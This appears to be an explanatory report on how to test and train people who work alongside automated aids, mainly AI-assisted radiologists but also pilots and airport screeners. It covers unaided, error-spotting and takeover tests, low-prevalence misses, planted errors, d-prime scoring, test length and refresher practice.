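In 2025 the British government announced a trial of AI in breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women. Readers already have years of unaided PERFORMS scores, a baseline that the studies of airline pilots lacked. If readers keep taking PERFORMS without AI after they start using AI at work, the programme can measure whether their unaided performance changes.

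### Do the tests preserve skill or prevent harm?

Flying on a large airline is very safe, but that record does not show how much pilot testing adds, because better aircraft, air traffic control and accident investigation all contribute to it. More specific evidence about pilots indicates that the current tests leave gaps.

The auditors cite a study by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation in which 30 experienced American airline pilots flew with only basic instruments. The FAA's standard was 4 on a five-point scale, but the pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. Yet 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The sample was small, but these were working pilots subject to the FAA's regular checks, and passing those checks had evidently not ensured that they could meet the standard without their usual aids.

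The recency rule also appears too weak to keep hand-flying precise. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested were making about ten landings every 90 days, more than three times the American minimum, yet about a quarter strayed outside the limits for a licence test. Three landings may still be enough to stop a pilot from becoming completely unfamiliar with an aircraft.

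Predictable tests are another problem. The auditors describe a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies both as scripted events, as airlines often present them in training, and in less predictable conditions. It found that the responses pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights. The FAA accepts in its 2022 circular that many required exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's true skill. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the steering display, automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control.

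Failure rates on the national test for reading cervical smears fell in the years after testing began. Readers may have become better at their work or more used to the test, and some weak readers may have stopped reading smears, which would still help patients. But a higher pass rate is not evidence that laboratories miss fewer cancers, and laboratories were also changing their equipment and methods over the same years.

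Reactor operators are the hardest group to study because serious accidents are too rare to show whether plants with better test results have fewer of them. Researchers could instead compare smaller events, such as operating errors that had no serious consequences. NRC inspectors already examine whether plants change their training after operators make mistakes on the job, so some of the necessary records exist.

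Breast screening is the best place to find out whether testing prevents harm. The programme records which women each reader recalled and which later turned out to have cancer, so researchers can check whether low scores on the test sets predict missed cancers in real work. Even a strong link would show only that the test identifies weaker readers. To learn whether testing improves readers, the programme could randomly assign some screening centres to more frequent test sets and compare how many cancers readers in each group miss over the following years.

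## What should a periodic test contain, and how should it be scored?

A periodic test should reproduce the job the person is there to do. If they must replace a failed system, they should do the task without it. If they must catch the system's errors, the test should include some errors while the system is running. If they must take over suddenly, they should have to do so in the middle of a task. The examiner should count false alarms as well as hits, and usually needs far more cases than the ten slides in the American test for cervical smear readers.

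### Three tests for three jobs

In an unaided test, a radiologist reads new scans with the software off. She should have exactly what she would still have if the software failed, such as the patient's history and earlier images. Gan and Gan point out that their measure of detection does not include how long a decision takes, so a hospital that must read urgent scans within minutes should also set a time limit or record the time for each scan.

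In an error-spotting test, the software stays on and some of its results are wrong. The examiner should separately score the three steps that Langer and colleagues distinguish (noticing, intervening and correcting), because a radiologist may doubt a result and still sign it. The errors should include both missed bleeds and harmless spots that the software has marked as bleeds. A radiologist who rechecks only the marked regions could catch every false mark but would find none of the missed bleeds.

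In a takeover test, the system stops without warning partway through the work. Suppose a radiologist has 20 scans in her queue and the software has processed 11 of them. She has to find out which 11, pick the most urgent of the rest and start reading it. The examiner can record how long she takes to make her first correct decision and what she gets wrong before she has caught up.

The same test suits people who supervise AI agents. An examiner could halt an agent partway through reorganising a customer database, then ask the supervisor what the agent has already changed, what it has left half done and whether to undo any of it.

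A takeover test gives only a few measurements per person, because anyone who has had one surprise will expect another. It is therefore better for judging a setup, such as a new handover screen, than for ranking individuals. Examiners can learn more from the test by stopping the system at random moments for many people.

Not everyone needs all three tests. A loan officer whose bank would pause lending during a failure needs only the error-spotting test, while a radiologist who works alone at night needs all three.

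An examiner who wants to compare a radiologist's scores with and without the software should not show her the same scans twice, since she may remember them. The examiner can instead split the scans into two sets. Half the radiologists read the first set with the software and the second without it, and the other half do the reverse. If one set is harder, the difference cancels out across the group.

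### Choosing the cases

Gan and Gan recommend cases that are new to the person and that somebody has judged independently. The correct answer must not come from the software or from a report that a radiologist wrote with its help. Otherwise, someone who always agrees with the software would get a perfect score. If no later scan or operation settles the answer, the hospital needs a panel of experts to read the scan without the software. If the panel cannot agree, the hospital may have to leave the scan out, but a test without doubtful scans is easier than real work.

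The test cases should also resemble the cases people would face if the software failed. If a power cut takes the software down, the radiologist faces the usual mixture of patients. But Gan and Gan note that a checker may also fail because the work has moved outside the range its makers validated it on, which leaves people with unfamiliar cases. If a hospital buys a new scanner whose images the software misreads, a test using images from the old scanner will not show whether the radiologists can read the new ones on their own.

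It therefore helps to list the likely failures before choosing the cases. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's audit office, criticised the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, for neglecting this step. Two TSA offices tested screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. One office chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement instead of the agency's own risk assessments, so the TSA could not be confident that it was testing the most likely threats.

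Real errors may be too rare to fill a test, so the examiner may have to plant some, much as software engineers put faults into a program to see whether their tests find them. The score applies only to the kinds of error the examiner planted, so a hospital that needs its radiologists to find small bleeds near the skull has to include them in the test.

Planted errors can also look fake. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the resulting images look artificial, which could undermine the method. In an earlier study at one international airport, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. A hospital could check its own planted scans by showing them to people with no medical training. If they can pick out the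 altered scans, the test is measuring how well people recognise edited images.

### People miss more when targets are rare

A test usually contains many more errors than ordinary work does, and this alone can make people look better at catching errors than they are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for target objects in simulated baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one in 100 did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

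Trained professionals also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which experts missed 30% of cancers when the mammograms were part of their clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. A hospital that relied on the test alone would have underestimated its readers' miss rate by more than half.

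The rarest targets are the easiest to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, pointed out that a particular sign of cancer may be much rarer than cancer itself.

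People who rarely encounter targets may be losing the ability to recognise them, or they may be demanding more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true average may be lower than 1.8, but the direction was very consistent. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

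People may still get worse at telling targets apart in some kinds of work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) points to data suggesting that this happens to mammogram readers when cancers are rare.

Feedback can make people even more reluctant. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An examiner who wants people to stay alert should therefore give feedback only on the planted errors or at the end of the test.

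### Planting errors in daily work

Airports try to deal with the rarity of real threats by showing screeners fake ones, using a technology called threat image projection. The system inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener flags a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. EU rules require additional training for screeners who find too few planted threats.

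*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, compared how well airport screeners found planted threats with how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The data on planted threats covered 1.2 million of them, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in the covert tests, with about 1.5 times the odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. But screeners found only 79% of the real items on average, which was lower than their hit rate for planted threats, so a screener who scores 90% on planted threats won't necessarily find 90% of real ones.

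Planted errors and scheduled examinations measure different things.

| | Scheduled examination | Planted errors in daily work |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | What people can do when they try | What they do on an ordinary day |
| Errors among the cases | As many as the examiner wants | Few, unless planting takes up a lot of time |
| Aid on or off | Either | Usually on |
| False alarms | Easy to count, since every answer is known | Hard to count, since most cases are real |
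| Main danger | People prepare for it | A planted error affects somebody |

An organisation that depends on people both to catch errors and to take over from an automated system needs to test them in examinations and with cases planted in their everyday work. A radiologist who catches 90% of bleeds in an examination but only 60% of the planted ones at work probably has the skill but isn't applying it.

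Planted errors may also improve the work itself. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues showed in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013) that new American screeners, too, miss rare threats. They gave the screeners five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners found more in that set and still did better in the last one, when threats were rare again.

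Short bursts of target-rich images with feedback are one of the few remedies that have worked. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier series of experiments tested seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only the bursts raised the hit rate, and they also increased false alarms.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

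The gain did not extend to other targets. In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. If all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but did not look at more of the display. A hospital that always plants the same kind of bleed may therefore make its radiologists better at finding that kind but no others.

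In Australian breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Chen and Howe hoped that one could do the job if she spent the time saved on extra images with known cancers, which would make cancers seem common. They tested this on volunteers with artificial images, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, hits and false alarms both rose, and they found no convincing sign that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. They advised against a clinical trial.

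The students in Becker's experiments searched for a perfectly clear letter, so they had little reason to raise false alarms. Bleeds and tumours are often ambiguous, so Chen and Howe's results seem the better guide for them. If so, planting errors would make radiologists more willing to report a doubtful finding, which is useful if missed bleeds do much more harm than false alarms.

Planting errors is also riskier in a hospital than at an airport. Putting a fake gun in a real bag harms nobody, but if a hospital hid one of the software's correct marks on a real patient's scan, the radiologist might miss a bleed. It would be safer to add an old scan to her queue under an invented name and tell her it was a test as soon as she signs the report, before anyone can act on it. Reading these scans would still take up her time, so an emergency department should not add them while urgent patients are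 waiting.

### Warnings, gaming and surveillance

People often do better when they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people during a search improved their detection overall, though they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. A radiologist who gets a month's notice of an examination may sleep well and revise beforehand, so her score will show what she can do at her best.

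A test of ordinary performance has to be a surprise, and staff may find ways to learn about it beforehand. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* reports that screeners in San Francisco and in Jackson, Mississippi, knew in advance about undercover tests in 2003 and 2004. DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA’s Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) reports that in April 2006 a message headed "NOTICE OF POSSIBLE SECURITY TEST" went out on the TSA's own communication system. The acting manager who wanted it sent told investigators he had thought it was about unauthorised tests by outsiders.

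An organisation that tests itself may get flattering results even when the tests are unannounced. GAO reports that an independent contractor repeated the TSA's covert tests of its screeners and found that the agency's own figures probably overstated their performance. Some airports had also failed to report screeners' results. An outside body should therefore run at least some of the tests. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general still does this, and CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that a recent round of undercover tests found serious vulnerabilities at American checkpoints.

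People can also learn to pass without getting better at the job. If the employer counts only hits, the easiest way to score well is to flag everything doubtful. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates rose over four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images once the average hit rate approaches 90%, because the test can no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones at that point.

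A less obvious danger is that people stop believing in real errors. A screener who has seen hundreds of planted guns and never a real one may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing there. Buser and colleagues cite this as one reason to keep running covert tests with real objects.

Planted errors also produce a continuous record of each person's mistakes. Some airports use this record to reward or penalise screeners, which gives them a reason to take the test seriously but also to share descriptions of the planted images with one another. An employer can reduce this conflict by telling staff that it plants errors but not when, using the results mainly to choose training, and judging no individual until it has enough cases. It shouldn't deceive people about their results. In some experiments, researchers made people more alert by telling them they had missed targets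 that were never there, but staff who discovered such a lie would have little reason to trust later results.

### Scoring hits and false alarms together

Suppose one radiologist flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 30% of clean scans, while another flags 70% and 5%. The first has the higher hit rate, but she may only be more willing to flag scans. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well a radiologist can tell scans with a bleed from clean ones, separately from how willing she is to report a bleed.

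It rests on a simple model. Each scan gives the radiologist a stronger or weaker impression that there is a bleed. Her impressions of clean scans form a bell curve around a low average, and her impressions of scans with bleeds form another around a higher average. She flags every scan whose impression is above some threshold. If she lowers the threshold, hits and false alarms both increase, but the distance between the two averages stays the same. That distance, measured in standard deviations, is d′:

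d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its average, so *z*(50%) is 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point 1.282 standard deviations above the average, so *z*(90%) is 1.282. Percentages under 50% give negative values, such as −1.645 for *z*(5%). Most spreadsheet programs can calculate these values.

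A radiologist with a 50% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To reach 90% hits with the same false-alarm rate, she needs a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. Someone who flags bleeds and clean scans equally often has a d′ of 0. Of the two radiologists above, the one who flags 90% of bleeds and 30% of clean scans has a d′ of 1.81, and the one who flags 70% and 5% has a d′ of 2.17, so the second is better at telling bleeds from clean scans.

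The index also helps estimate from an examination score how someone might perform at work. Suppose half the scans in an examination contain a bleed, and a radiologist flags 84% of those and 16% of the clean scans, which gives a d′ of about 2. Bleeds are rare at work, so she becomes more reluctant to flag scans and flags only 2% of the clean ones. If her d′ is still 2, she now catches only about 47% of bleeds. Her skill hasn't changed, but a hospital that expected her to catch 84% would greatly overestimate how many bleeds she finds.

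A perfect score causes a problem because *z*(100%) is infinite. Researchers commonly replace a perfect hit rate with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases with an error. Someone who catches all ten errors is then scored as catching 95%, and someone who catches all 100 as catching 99.5%, so a short test cannot show that anyone is excellent.

The model also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. An examiner can check this by asking people to rate their confidence in each answer instead of answering only yes or no. If the widths differ, Gan and Gan recommend a version of the index that allows for the difference.

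### How many cases a test needs

Chance has a large effect on short tests. Suppose a test has ten equally difficult cases and people need nine correct answers to pass. Someone who is right 95% of the time passes in 91% of attempts, while someone who is right 80% of the time passes in 38%. With the same 90% pass mark, a longer test separates these two people much better.

| Cases | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing if 95% accurate | Chance of passing if 80% accurate |
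|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 91% | 38% |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 21% |
| 50 | 45 | 96% | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 99% | Under 1% |

Retakes mostly help the weaker candidate. If candidates can take the ten-case test twice and need to pass only once, the chance of passing rises from 91% to 99% for the more accurate candidate and from 38% to 61% for the less accurate one.

Measuring d′ takes even more cases. A test with 100 error cases and 100 clean ones gives a standard error of about 0.25 for someone who catches 50% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the clean cases. Her true d′ could easily be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1, which at a 5% false-alarm rate means catching between 32% and 68% of errors. If she takes a similar test a year later, her score has to fall by about 0.7 before the hospital can be reasonably sure she has got worse.

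For a person who raises about five false alarms in 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan show that adding clean cases reduces the standard error more than adding errors. With 400 clean cases and the same 100 errors, it falls to about 0.16. With 400 errors and 100 clean cases, it would fall only to about 0.22. This is because one or two false alarms more or fewer in 100 clean cases make a big difference to *z*. Clean cases are usually also easier to find.

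Planting these cases in daily work lets a hospital spread them over several months. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted threats an airport needs to score its screeners reliably. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7 for a first impression and at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person. On average, the airport needed 125 planted threats per screener for 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Screeners saw about 345 in half a year.

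The airport's data closely followed a standard rule for how reliability grows. If a test has reliability *r* and the examiner makes it *k* times as long, the new reliability is

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore takes about 1.7 times as many cases, and going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many. These multiples apply to other tests, but the number of cases needed to reach 0.7 may differ. When nearly all screeners did well, the airport needed 189 planted threats to reach 0.7 instead of 93, because the screeners' scores were so similar.

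If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and the hospital plants an error in 2% of them, she sees one planted error a day and needs most of a working year to see 214. Planted errors alone would therefore be slow to reveal a decline in any one person's skill. A hospital can get an earlier warning by pooling results across a department, although the pooled results wouldn't show whose skill is falling.

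### Scoring the system on the same cases

Gan and Gan propose also scoring the aid by itself on the same cases, which shows how much the person and the aid each contribute. In their model, the square of the combined d′ is the sum of the squared d′ values of the independent sources of evidence. A radiologist with a d′ of 1.645 and software with a d′ of 2.5 should therefore reach a d′ of about 2.99 together, since 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96. With 5% false alarms, the radiologist alone catches 50% of errors, the software alone catches 80% and the two together should catch 91%.

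If she reaches only 2.6 with the software on, the square is 6.76, well short of 8.96 and barely above the figure for the software alone. The cause may be deference, overlapping evidence, or a display that shows her only a mark or no mark and leaves out the software's confidence level. The shortfall measures the combined effect of these problems but does not separate them. If she and the software together score above 2.99, the software is probably making her expertise more useful.

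One person's test can rarely settle this. With 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, the shortfall in this example is about 2.2, with a standard error of roughly 2, so chance could easily explain it. A hospital would have to combine results from several radiologists.

The same method can convert a detection target into a skill requirement. A target of 90% hits with 5% false alarms needs a d′ of 2.926, or 8.56 when squared. In Gan and Gan's example, people without the specialist training already score 0.25 on this squared scale, so training and practice must supply the other 8.31. An organisation whose staff now catch 50% of errors at the same false-alarm rate has 2.46 from training and practice, so it would need about 3.4 times as much skill. If a weaker backup checker would still be running, the square of its d′ is also subtracted from the requirement.

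Testing the software regularly can also reveal an unnoticed failure. If its d′ falls on new cases from current work, it has become worse at distinguishing positive cases from negative ones, perhaps because the hospital's scanners or patients have changed. A radiologist's aided score would fall too, and without the software's own score, the hospital might send her for retraining when it should call the vendor.

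### Setting the pass mark

A hospital should set the pass mark for an unaided test by deciding how many missed bleeds it can accept while the software is down and how many false alarms it can handle, then calculating the d′ needed to meet both limits. It should not use the software's own score when the software outperforms everyone. Gan and Gan's strongest checker, for example, has a d′ of 4 and catches 99% of errors with 5% false alarms. If a hospital required that of its radiologists, they would all fail, and it would have nobody to read scans when the software was down.

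The pass mark for catching errors should depend on how much the person adds to the software's detection, which shrinks as the software improves. By the same formula, a radiologist with a d′ of 1.645 raises detection from 80% to 91% when working with software with a d′ of 2.5, but only from 99.1% to 99.6% when working with the strongest checker. Measuring such a small gain on ordinary cases would probably require more than a thousand errors.

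A more efficient test contains many of the software's known mistakes. The examiner measures how many of them the radiologist corrects and how many correct results she spoils, then weights the two figures by how often the software is wrong in routine use. If the software is wrong in one case in 100 and she catches half of its errors, she must override fewer than about 0.5% of its correct results to fix more than she spoils. The hospital would need to see her override none of 600 correct results to be about 95% confident that she stays below that limit. Few hospitals will test each radiologist on that many cases, so most may have to judge the department as a whole.

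The pass mark also has to allow for chance. Suppose the requirement is a d′ of 1.645 and the standard error is 0.25. If the pass mark equals the requirement, someone whose true d′ is only 1.4 still passes about one time in six. Raising the mark to about 2.05 would reduce the chance of passing to 5% for someone who only just meets the requirement. But someone would then need a true d′ of about 2.5 to pass 95% of the time, and the hospital would send many capable people for retraining.

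Two cutoff scores are better than one. People above 2.05 pass, people below about 1.25 fail, and those in between read more cases until the result is clear. Most of the extra testing then goes to people whose results are in doubt. The employer should decide before the test what happens to those who fail, so that a shortage of staff does not influence the decision.

Some mistakes may be serious enough to need their own rule, like the one that fails a cervical smear reader for calling a cancer normal. Such rules need care because even very good readers sometimes miss a dangerous case. If a radiologist finds 98% of large bleeds and the test contains five, she will miss at least one bleed in about 10% of tests. The examiner could give her more scans with large bleeds before deciding whether she fails.

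A hospital should keep its passing score even if hardly any of its radiologists can reach it, because the score was based on the number of missed bleeds the hospital was willing to accept, and that number has not changed. Grading the radiologists against one another would automatically lower the passing score to whatever most of them can manage. If too few of them reach the passing score after retraining, the hospital has to stop relying on them as its safeguard against missed bleeds and find another.

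## How should practice and retraining be arranged between tests?

Short, frequent practice generally preserves skill better than one long course a year. People who work with automation also need to practice the task unaided, to maintain the skill, and to encounter system failures during practice, so that they keep checking the system. Much of the evidence comes from resuscitation training and laboratory simulations, so employers applying it to AI-assisted work should use their own tests to see whether the practice is working.

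### Handing the task back for a few minutes

In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, people worked in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system handled the engines, and they had to notice when it failed. They caught few of the failures in the first 40 minutes.

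Halfway through the second session, the researchers had some participants do the engine task themselves for ten minutes. One group included everyone in this manual period, while another included only those whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. Both groups detected significantly more of the automation's failures after it resumed. In the comparison groups, the automation handled the engine task throughout.

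Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual period probably restored people's attention. Margondai and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of recovery. A person can regain an active, questioning attitude within a session, but competence that has faded over months returns only with sustained practice. They warn that a system which restores only the attitude may make people feel in control when they are not.

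The benefit may also be short-lived. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested 54 students over four 25-minute sessions and repeatedly gave them manual control for only five minutes at a time. The students caught more malfunctions and reacted faster during manual control, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the experiment, with only nine students in each condition, may have been too small to detect a lasting effect.

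Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of systems that shift work between people and machines as conditions change. These systems improved how people handled failures by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long run. Two had people do the task manually afterwards. One found no difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other found signs of a slight decline.

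Systems that shifted control in response to a person's performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits in Johnson's analysis. Some people felt punished by the switch, or worried that the machine would take over if they faltered. A hospital could avoid this by giving every radiologist a block of unmarked scans at a set point in the shift. This should help them stay alert for the rest of the shift, but they will need more practice to stay good at reading scans unaided.

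### Meeting the system's failures in training

Telling people that a system can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students (one was later excluded) to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, software raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

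The researchers warned all the students that the software might fail. For half of them, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers told these students afterwards which faults they had overlooked. All the students then took a 100-minute test in which the software handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The latter group had also checked the system more often while everything seemed normal, taking 19 readings a minute compared with 14. When the software missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the students who had only been warned had learned the same lesson from the first miss.

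The training did not protect students against a different kind of failure. The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of these students had called up every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. An earlier experiment by the same team found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

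A radiologist's training should therefore cover each important way her software can fail, such as missing a bleed, marking a harmless spot as a bleed or wrongly estimating urgency. The students took their test on the same day as their training, so the experiment does not show how often she would need to repeat hers.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some of the trained students still overlooked the fault. An employer can expect this kind of training to reduce the bias but still needs to plant errors to measure how much remains.

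### Short refreshers and simulators

Resuscitation is well suited to research on refreshers because staff rarely do it, they must do it well immediately, and a mannequin can measure every chest compression. In *Improving CPR quality with distributed practice and real-time feedback in pediatric healthcare providers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned hospital staff to the usual annual course or to brief, regular practice on a mannequin that showed them how well they were doing. After a year, just over half of those who practised regularly met a demanding standard for compressions on an adult mannequin, compared with about 15% of those who took the annual course.

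The two groups differed in feedback as well as frequency. A second trial, *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues, 2019), varied only how often people practised. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly gave excellent CPR, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year. But the monthly group had only 26 people left in the analysis, while each of the others had nearly 50, so less keen or less able people may have dropped out of the most demanding schedule.

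Monthly practice is a reasonable starting point for other critical skills that people seldom use, but it may suit chest compressions better than reading scans. A compression is a single movement with a known correct depth and rate. The bleeds on scans vary widely, and a ten-minute session can cover only a few kinds, so a hospital would have to change the cases each month.

What people do in a practice session matters as much as how often they practice. In deliberate practice, a person works repeatedly on a specific weakness, gets immediate feedback and moves on to harder cases only after mastering easier ones. McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues (2011) pooled 14 studies that compared this kind of practice on medical simulators with traditional clinical training. The results favored the simulator practice, with a correlation of 0.71 between type of training and results, equivalent to a difference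 of about two standard deviations.

Part of this very large effect probably reflects the comparison. Traditional training often doesn't schedule practice, so a trainee may perform a procedure only a few times, and many of the studies tested people on simulators like those the trained group had used. A hospital study by Barsuk and colleagues (2009) gives better evidence that the skill carries over. After doctors in an intensive care unit had used a simulator to practise inserting catheters into large veins, bloodstream infections fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The study compared infection rates over time, so other improvements in hygiene may have contributed.

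### When a test is also practice

Taking a test can strengthen memory of the material tested. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered slightly more than those who had tested themselves (81% compared with 75%), but a week later they remembered less (42% compared with 56%).

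Retrieving something from memory seems to make it easier to retrieve again, while rereading it mainly makes it feel familiar. Retrieval is also closer to what people have to do later, without the text in front of them. Tests also show people what they have forgotten, so they know what to study.

The effect extends to some practical skills. Kromann and colleagues (2009) gave medical students a four-hour resuscitation course. One group trained for all four hours, and the other trained for three and a half hours and then took a half-hour test. Two weeks later, the tested group scored about 83% and the other group about 73%.

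It is less clear how far the benefit of testing extends to complex work. Van Gog and Sweller argued in 2015 that the benefit shrinks or disappears when people must understand many connected pieces of information at once. Karpicke and Aue replied that their definition of complexity was unclear and that they had left out experiments in which testing did help people learn complex texts. Even if Karpicke and Aue are right, remembering a text is different from judging a new case. A radiologist who remembers the answer to last year's test scan gains little unless she also learns what to look for in new scans.

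Feedback after a test is essential. The examiner should show the radiologist the scans she got wrong and have her find the bleed herself before explaining it. The hospital then has to retire those scans from the formal test.

### Fitting practice into the working week

Employers can build practice into AI-assisted work in several ways, which maintain different skills.

| Arrangement | What it maintains | Main weakness |
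|---|---|---|
| Unaided shifts | The whole job at its normal pace | People may receive worse service |
| Rotation to a post without the system | The whole job, with weeks of repetition | Skill fades again after the person returns |
| Simulators and old cases | Rare and dangerous situations | Artificial conditions and no real consequences |
| Recording one's own judgement first | Independent judgement on every case | Extra time, and a temptation to write anything |

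Unaided shifts suit jobs where ordinary cases are varied enough to keep people in practice. Some aids can stay on during these shifts. The FAA advises airlines to let pilots fly with different combinations of aids, for example with the steering display on but the autopilot and automatic throttle off. A radiologist could work some days with the software's marks hidden but its sorting of urgent cases still on. This is easier to arrange than a fully unaided day, but she gets no practice in setting her own priorities, so she also needs some sessions with the sorting off.

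Practising without an automated aid matters more when the aid does most of the task. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids in the laboratory and found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated one.

Rotating people between tasks can protect their attention and maintain their skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for the first purpose for people who supervise AI agents, along with training in how to recognise their own fatigue. Moving a tired supervisor to other work for an hour protects her attention, but it maintains her skill only if the other work uses it. A programmer who alternates between approving code from two different agents gets no practice at writing code.

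Some people get too little practice even under a good policy. On long flights with relief crews, several pilots share one takeoff and one landing. The FAA tells airlines to make sure relief pilots regularly get time at the controls. A hospital has the same problem if its senior radiologists spend their days checking reports or managing the department. It should reserve practice time for anyone it would call on in an outage.

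If the radiologist records her own judgement before she sees the software's, she can practise on every case without depriving the patient of the software. Working in this order should also make her less likely to defer to the software, because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people agree with an AI more often when they see its decision before forming their own.

But greater independence is not always better. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People may defend an answer once they have committed to it. A hospital that adopts this method should therefore have a second person review disagreements with the AI, at least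 when a mistake could be serious.

A busy radiologist may also start entering "normal" on every scan to reveal the software's answer. The hospital can detect this by scoring the radiologist's first answers. It could also require a first answer on only one scan in five, which would take less time and might lead radiologists to think more about each one.

A sensible arrangement for a radiologist would be to record her own answers on a sample of live scans before seeing the software's, hold a short monthly session on rare bleeds from old cases, and run an occasional surprise exercise in which the software stops. A bank that would pause lending during an outage could skip the surprise exercise and concentrate on showing its loan officers the system's mistakes.

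### Practising on real patients and passengers

Unaided practice on live cases exposes today's patients to risk for the benefit of future ones. Suppose the software finds 95% of bleeds, the radiologists find 75%, and the department reads 200 live scans a month unaided. If one scan in 20 contains a bleed, the radiologists would miss about two more bleeds a month than the software alone would, or 24 a year.

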